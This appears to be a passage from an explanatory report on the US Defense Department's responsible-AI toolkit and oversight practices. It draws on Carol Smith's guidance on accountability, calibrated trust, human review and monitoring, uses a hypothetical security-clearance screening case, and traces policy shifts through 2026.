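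The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) tried out the toolkit with prospective contractors in November 2023. Its slides for the session described imaginary bids, including one for a system to screen job candidates and another for a system to recognize hostile forces in a war zone. Participants discussed the risks, then used the toolkit to check whether their budgets covered responsible AI. Organizers also asked participants what would prevent them from using such a site. The session demonstrated the toolkit and gathered feedback, but it could not show how vendors would behave with real money at stake.

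Smith's contribution at this stage was a project to develop templates for impact assessment and harm analysis for CDAO. Her August 2023 plan called for research on users' needs, trials with development teams in spring 2024, and tested templates by October 2024. The plan excluded "very high risk implementations of AI", so the templates would not have covered some of the systems for which harm modeling matters most.

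The toolkit was still a minimum viable product, an early version with only basic functions, when Brooks (2024) presented it in August 2024 in *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*. A version for acquisition teams was still planned. In December 2024, CDAO publicly launched a separate version for generative AI.

It is unclear whether program teams are using either toolkit in 2026. A budget summary in HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* includes plans to pilot the toolkits, run validation exercises and consolidate responsible AI funding in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, but it doesn't show that the pilots took place. In August 2025, DoD moved CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In January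 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy to refocus CDAO on faster adoption of AI, starting with seven priority projects. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy treats "responsible AI" as one of the "blockers" to remove, and redefines the term under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". A program manager can still use the worksheets' questions without being ordered to, but now has less reason to expect support for the time and money they take.

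## Who is accountable for an AI system, and what does oversight involve?

In her 2022 talk on human-centered AI, Smith said that people must keep ultimate control of an AI system, including the ability to monitor and limit its risks. She said they must also take responsibility for any final decision about a person's life, quality of life, health or reputation. By 2024 she had made the wording firmer, saying that a person is "always responsible" for such decisions.

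She adds a rule that somebody must explain any significant decision a system makes itself, and that people must be able to override, appeal and reverse it. The program must also explicitly divide responsibilities between people and the system. The two rules are compatible only if a machine's decision stays provisional until a person has had a real chance to change it.

### Suspending a security clearance

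Suppose a DoD office uses software to search the financial records of employees who hold security clearances. The software flags an analyst with a large unexplained debt and recommends suspending her clearance. She could lose her job, and her colleagues may assume she did something wrong, so the decision affects her quality of life and her reputation.

When software flags a financial risk, the analyst needs to know which debt it found and in which record, because the debt may belong to someone with the same name. The adjudicator, the official who decides the case, needs the authority to reject the flag, time to read the original records, and a boss who won't hold the disagreement against her. An appeal should go to an official who didn't make the first decision.

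To reverse the suspension, the office has to restore the clearance and correct the record, because otherwise the same debt may trigger another flag next month. The analyst's reputation is harder to restore, which is a reason to check a flag before acting on it, unless the danger is urgent.

The office also has to decide who does what. The software might search and rank the records, while the adjudicator confirms whose debt it is and makes the decision. But other people also affected the result. The vendor chose how much debt triggers a flag, the program manager accepted the error rate, and a supervisor decided how many files an adjudicator must finish each day. In *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025) propose mapping the points where people or software have a choice of action and asking where responsibility for the consequences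 might lie. Without such a map, the adjudicator could be blamed for the effects of a debt threshold she hadn't seen.

Smith seems to hold the makers of an AI system accountable as well. In UX Podcast's *Building trust in AI*, a 2023 interview recorded at a design conference, she said "we want to build systems that we're willing to be responsible for". She doesn't say which failures the vendor is responsible for and which the government is, so each program has to settle that in advance.

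### Trust and trustworthiness

Smith treats trust as a person's state of mind. *Navigating the Complexity of Trust* (Smith, 2021) defines it as confidence in a good outcome that leads someone to hand over control of something important. Trust changes after a good or bad experience, and it can also decay when people see no new evidence that the system works.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system. A trustworthy system provides evidence that it is dependable in its context of use, and its users know what it can do as they use it. Smith thinks a team can measure trustworthiness, but that trust is too personal and changeable to measure easily. People may trust a bad system because it writes well, or distrust a good one because a colleague complained about it.

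She wants users to have calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, in which people give the system tasks it wasn't built for, and distrust leads to disuse, in which they stop using it even where it would help. In her 2024 example, a colleague called Robin has had good results from generative AI and so asks it to retrieve exact wording, which it does badly. Robin then distrusts it and may avoid it even for work it does well.

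The same could happen in the clearance office. An adjudicator who has seen the software find several hidden debts might start treating its score as a measure of loyalty. After the software makes one embarrassing mistake, the office might ignore every flag, including the correct ones. Smith told UX Podcast that lost trust is extremely hard to rebuild, particularly when the stakes are high.

More trust is not always better, and Smith advises that trust "should not be the default". Systems fail, adversaries tamper with data, and the people in charge get tired.

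### Why a human signature is weak oversight

Smith warned Navy buyers in 2025 that users with extremely high expectations of a system may decide it doesn't need oversight. This can happen even in a program that formally follows her rule by having a named official approve every decision.

Suppose the clearance software flags 500 people and is right about 450 of them. An adjudicator who finds it right nine times out of ten will probably begin to skim. If she catches 10 of the 50 errors and accepts the other 490 flags, the office wrongly suspends 40 people. She has agreed with the software 98 percent of the time, which a manager reading the log could easily mistake for proof that the software works. A perfect adjudicator would have agreed only 90 percent of the time. The office could check for missed errors by asking a second official to judge a sample of the files without seeing the software's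 recommendation.

Telling the adjudicator to pay attention may not help much. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) attributes the poor performance of people who supervise automation partly to lapses in vigilance, misplaced trust, poor feedback from the machine, and the lower engagement of people who have less to do.

Smith suggests changing the design instead. She borrows safety engineer Nancy Leveson's rule that actions leading to a safe state should be easy and actions leading to a hazard should be hard. An office breaks this rule if its adjudicators can approve a suspension with one click but have to write a page to reject it.

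Confidence scores could also help analysts see where to send extra resources. In 2024, Smith presented research by her SEI colleague Eric Heim in which a vision system is 96 percent confident about one detection and 22 percent confident about another. The scores have to be accurate, though. About nine in ten of the detections that a system marks as 90 percent certain should be right.

The hosts of UX Podcast asked whether a second AI could check the first. Smith thought this might make sense in some cases, but only with people involved, because both systems "could be completely wrong". If two programs each miss 10 percent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same error only 1 percent of the time. If they were trained on the same flawed data, both could miss it close to 10 percent of the time. A human adjudicator who reads the software's conclusion before the file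 isn't making an independent check either.

### Are people still better at judgment?

Human oversight works best if people can notice what the machine gets wrong. Smith claimed in 2022 that humans are "(still) better" at seven things: exposing bias, recognizing bias, identifying downstream impacts, judgment, responding to change, socio-political nuance, and considering context. She showed the same list in 2024. The US military partly shares this view. According to CSET's *Trusted Partners*, it wants human-machine teams in part to use human strengths such as "contextualized judgement".

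Smith cites a study that she and Amanda Muller prepared for UXPA 2022, a conference for user-experience professionals. It appears in Rosenfeld Media's reading list, *Operationalizing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*, as "Perceptions of Function Allocation between Humans and AI-Enabled Systems". Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. If the study measured perceptions, as the title indicates, it shows what people believed about this division, but only a head-to-head test could show whether people or machines do the tasks better. Smith's slides include no such test and no sample size.

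The list also needs updating as machines improve, which she acknowledges with the word "still." Forecasting is a reasonable test of one kind of judgment, because forecasters have to weigh incomplete evidence and later events show who was right. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with professional forecasters.

If AI systems match the professionals, "judgment" is too broad to list as something people do better. Such a result would also count against Smith's May 2025 advice to the Navy that large language models are not a good solution for forecasting. Her advice could still hold for a team predicting demand for spare parts from years of inventory data, since ordinary statistical tools may do that more cheaply.

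Forecasting contests don't test the rest of her list. An adjudicator may know that the analyst's debt came from a divorce she reported to her supervisor. This would give the adjudicator an advantage over the software in using context, but the advantage comes from access to information and would shrink if somebody gave the software the supervisor's notes.

Adding a person doesn't guarantee a better decision either. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* summarizes a study in which people and AI worked well together on open-ended creative tasks. On tasks that required choosing between defined options, either people alone or AI alone did better than the two together. Suspending a clearance is closer to choosing between defined options.

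The study's finding weakens the argument that a person should approve every machine decision to improve accuracy, but it weakens Smith's rule about responsibility much less. The analyst would need someone with the authority to hear her objection and correct the record even if the software made fewer mistakes than the adjudicator.

### Watching a system after delivery

Smith asks who can report problems that arise after delivery and to whom, whether to turn the system off, and who must be told. In her Navy paper, she notes that end users are usually the ones who discover AI failures. She wants them to have a warning within the system when it isn't working properly, a way to report that it is getting worse, and enough information to match their expectations to the risk.

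In the clearance office, the adjudicators are the end users, but the flagged employees may know about an error first, so their appeals can also serve as fault reports. If the office tracks appeals, it could notice, for example, ten successful ones about debts reported by the same credit bureau, which would suggest a problem with the bureau's data.

The office also needs to name who can switch the software off at any hour. That person would have to notify the adjudicators, the vendor and any employees with cases pending. Smith told UX Podcast that teams should plan how to shut a system off or return to an earlier version, and how to tell the people affected that it is unavailable.

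Drift is harder to notice than a breakdown. Smith says possible causes include failing sensors, unidentified biases, changes in the data pipeline, a change of context and rare cases that the training data didn't cover. If a credit bureau started reporting medical debts differently, the number of flags might double in a week even though nobody's finances had changed. The office would notice this if it tracked the weekly total. It should also check some employees the software didn't flag, because nobody appeals when the software misses a real risk.

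An overall error rate can hide bias. For example, the software might wrongly flag 1 percent of all employees but 4 percent of those who send money to relatives abroad. Smith recommends continuous monitoring for bias, shifts in the data, and brittleness, a tendency to fail when conditions change slightly. She also wants regular audits, with subject experts reviewing results and other staff maintaining the system.

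### DoD's monitoring in 2022 and since

DoD lacked the means to do much of this when the Defense Innovation Unit reviewed its projects in 2022. The department often didn't have the staff or tools to monitor how a vendor's system performed, so it depended on vendors to monitor themselves. The DoD offices that bought the systems rarely budgeted for monitoring after deployment.

Most vendors that reached the deployment stage hesitated or took a long time to share their plans for running and updating their models, unless the government specifically required it. Vendors also often gave low priority to tools for observing a model or explaining its output, because these were hard to add to existing software or the company had too few people. A clearance office working with such a vendor might learn of a surge in wrong flags only if the vendor chose to mention it.

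DIU also wrote in 2022 that, to its knowledge, nobody had yet audited a deployed AI system within the defense enterprise. DoD may have carried out audits since then. DIU recommended technical standards for audits, training for auditors, and monitoring tools that a central office such as CDAO could supply at little or no cost. It was already working with the Navy to buy some of these tools.

DoD has put more effort into measuring trust. In 2023 it set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, according to Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*. As part of that work, an Army laboratory measured trust among more than 80 soldiers in settings including table-top exercises, force-on-force exercises and simulations. The laboratory also created a survey about trust in AI weapons and used recordings from a live exercise to build a virtual experiment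 on the same terrain.

This is useful research on one of Smith's main concerns, and it extends to weapons, which she explicitly excluded from her 2025 guidance for the Navy. But it doesn't fill the gap DIU described. A survey can show that soldiers trust a system too much, but an auditor still has to find out whether the system performs as well after a year in the field as it did in testing.

### The six tenets of the 2022 Pathway

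DoD's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway addressed several of these problems on paper. Smith presented its six tenets as governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, the responsible AI ecosystem, and the AI workforce.

The governance tenet calls for continuous oversight of how DoD uses AI, across the department and within its component organizations. Smith's topics here include measures of progress, a collection of good examples, and ways for users and developers to report concerns. The analyst in the clearance case is neither a user nor a developer, so she might not have access to those reporting channels, but Smith's rule about appeals would cover her.

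Under requirements validation, DoD would write responsible AI into a system's official requirements, including joint performance requirements approved by the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a military review body. Smith says the requirements should be testable, relevant to operations and reusable. For example, a program could use 5,000 past cases with known outcomes to test a requirement that the software wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of employees in any listed group, but it could not test "the software shall be fair." A vendor whose software exceeded the 1 percent limit would have failed to deliver what the government ordered.

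Under the acquisition tenet, teams should consider risks from the start of a project, document them, and act on what they find. The amount of work depends on the technology's maturity, its sensitivity, and where people will use it. The tenet also calls for development "at the pace the Department needs". That wording gives a program manager little help in choosing between a deadline and another month of testing.

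The warfighter trust tenet is meant to build "justified confidence" through training, testing and real-time monitoring. This is close to Smith's calibrated trust. DoD also planned to share practices with allies, companies and universities under the ecosystem tenet, and to train its own staff under the workforce tenet. One idea was a department-wide program of responsible AI "champions".

### What remains in 2026

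Some of the oversight structure remains, including CDAO, though that office's priority is now faster adoption of AI. DoD adopted the five principles by memorandum, so its leaders can revise them the same way without going to Congress.

The January 2026 strategy redefined "responsible AI", so a program manager can no longer assume the phrase has its 2022 meaning. It is unclear whether the department still expects program offices to carry out the six tenets. An office that wants audits, appeals or access to a vendor's monitoring data would be wise to ask for each by name in the contract.

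The buying process also changed in March 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed all DoD components to adopt the Software Acquisition Pathway, an existing procedure for buying software. Two months later, Smith based her Navy guidance on that procedure. She asked buyers to find out what resources they would have for monitoring, and to let users try a system in their normal workplace before purchase. She presented these steps as a way to buy good systems quickly, so at least some of her advice is compatible with an emphasis on speed.

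Smith has made no known public response to the January 2026 strategy. Her April 2026 article with O'Hearn still recommends continuous monitoring.
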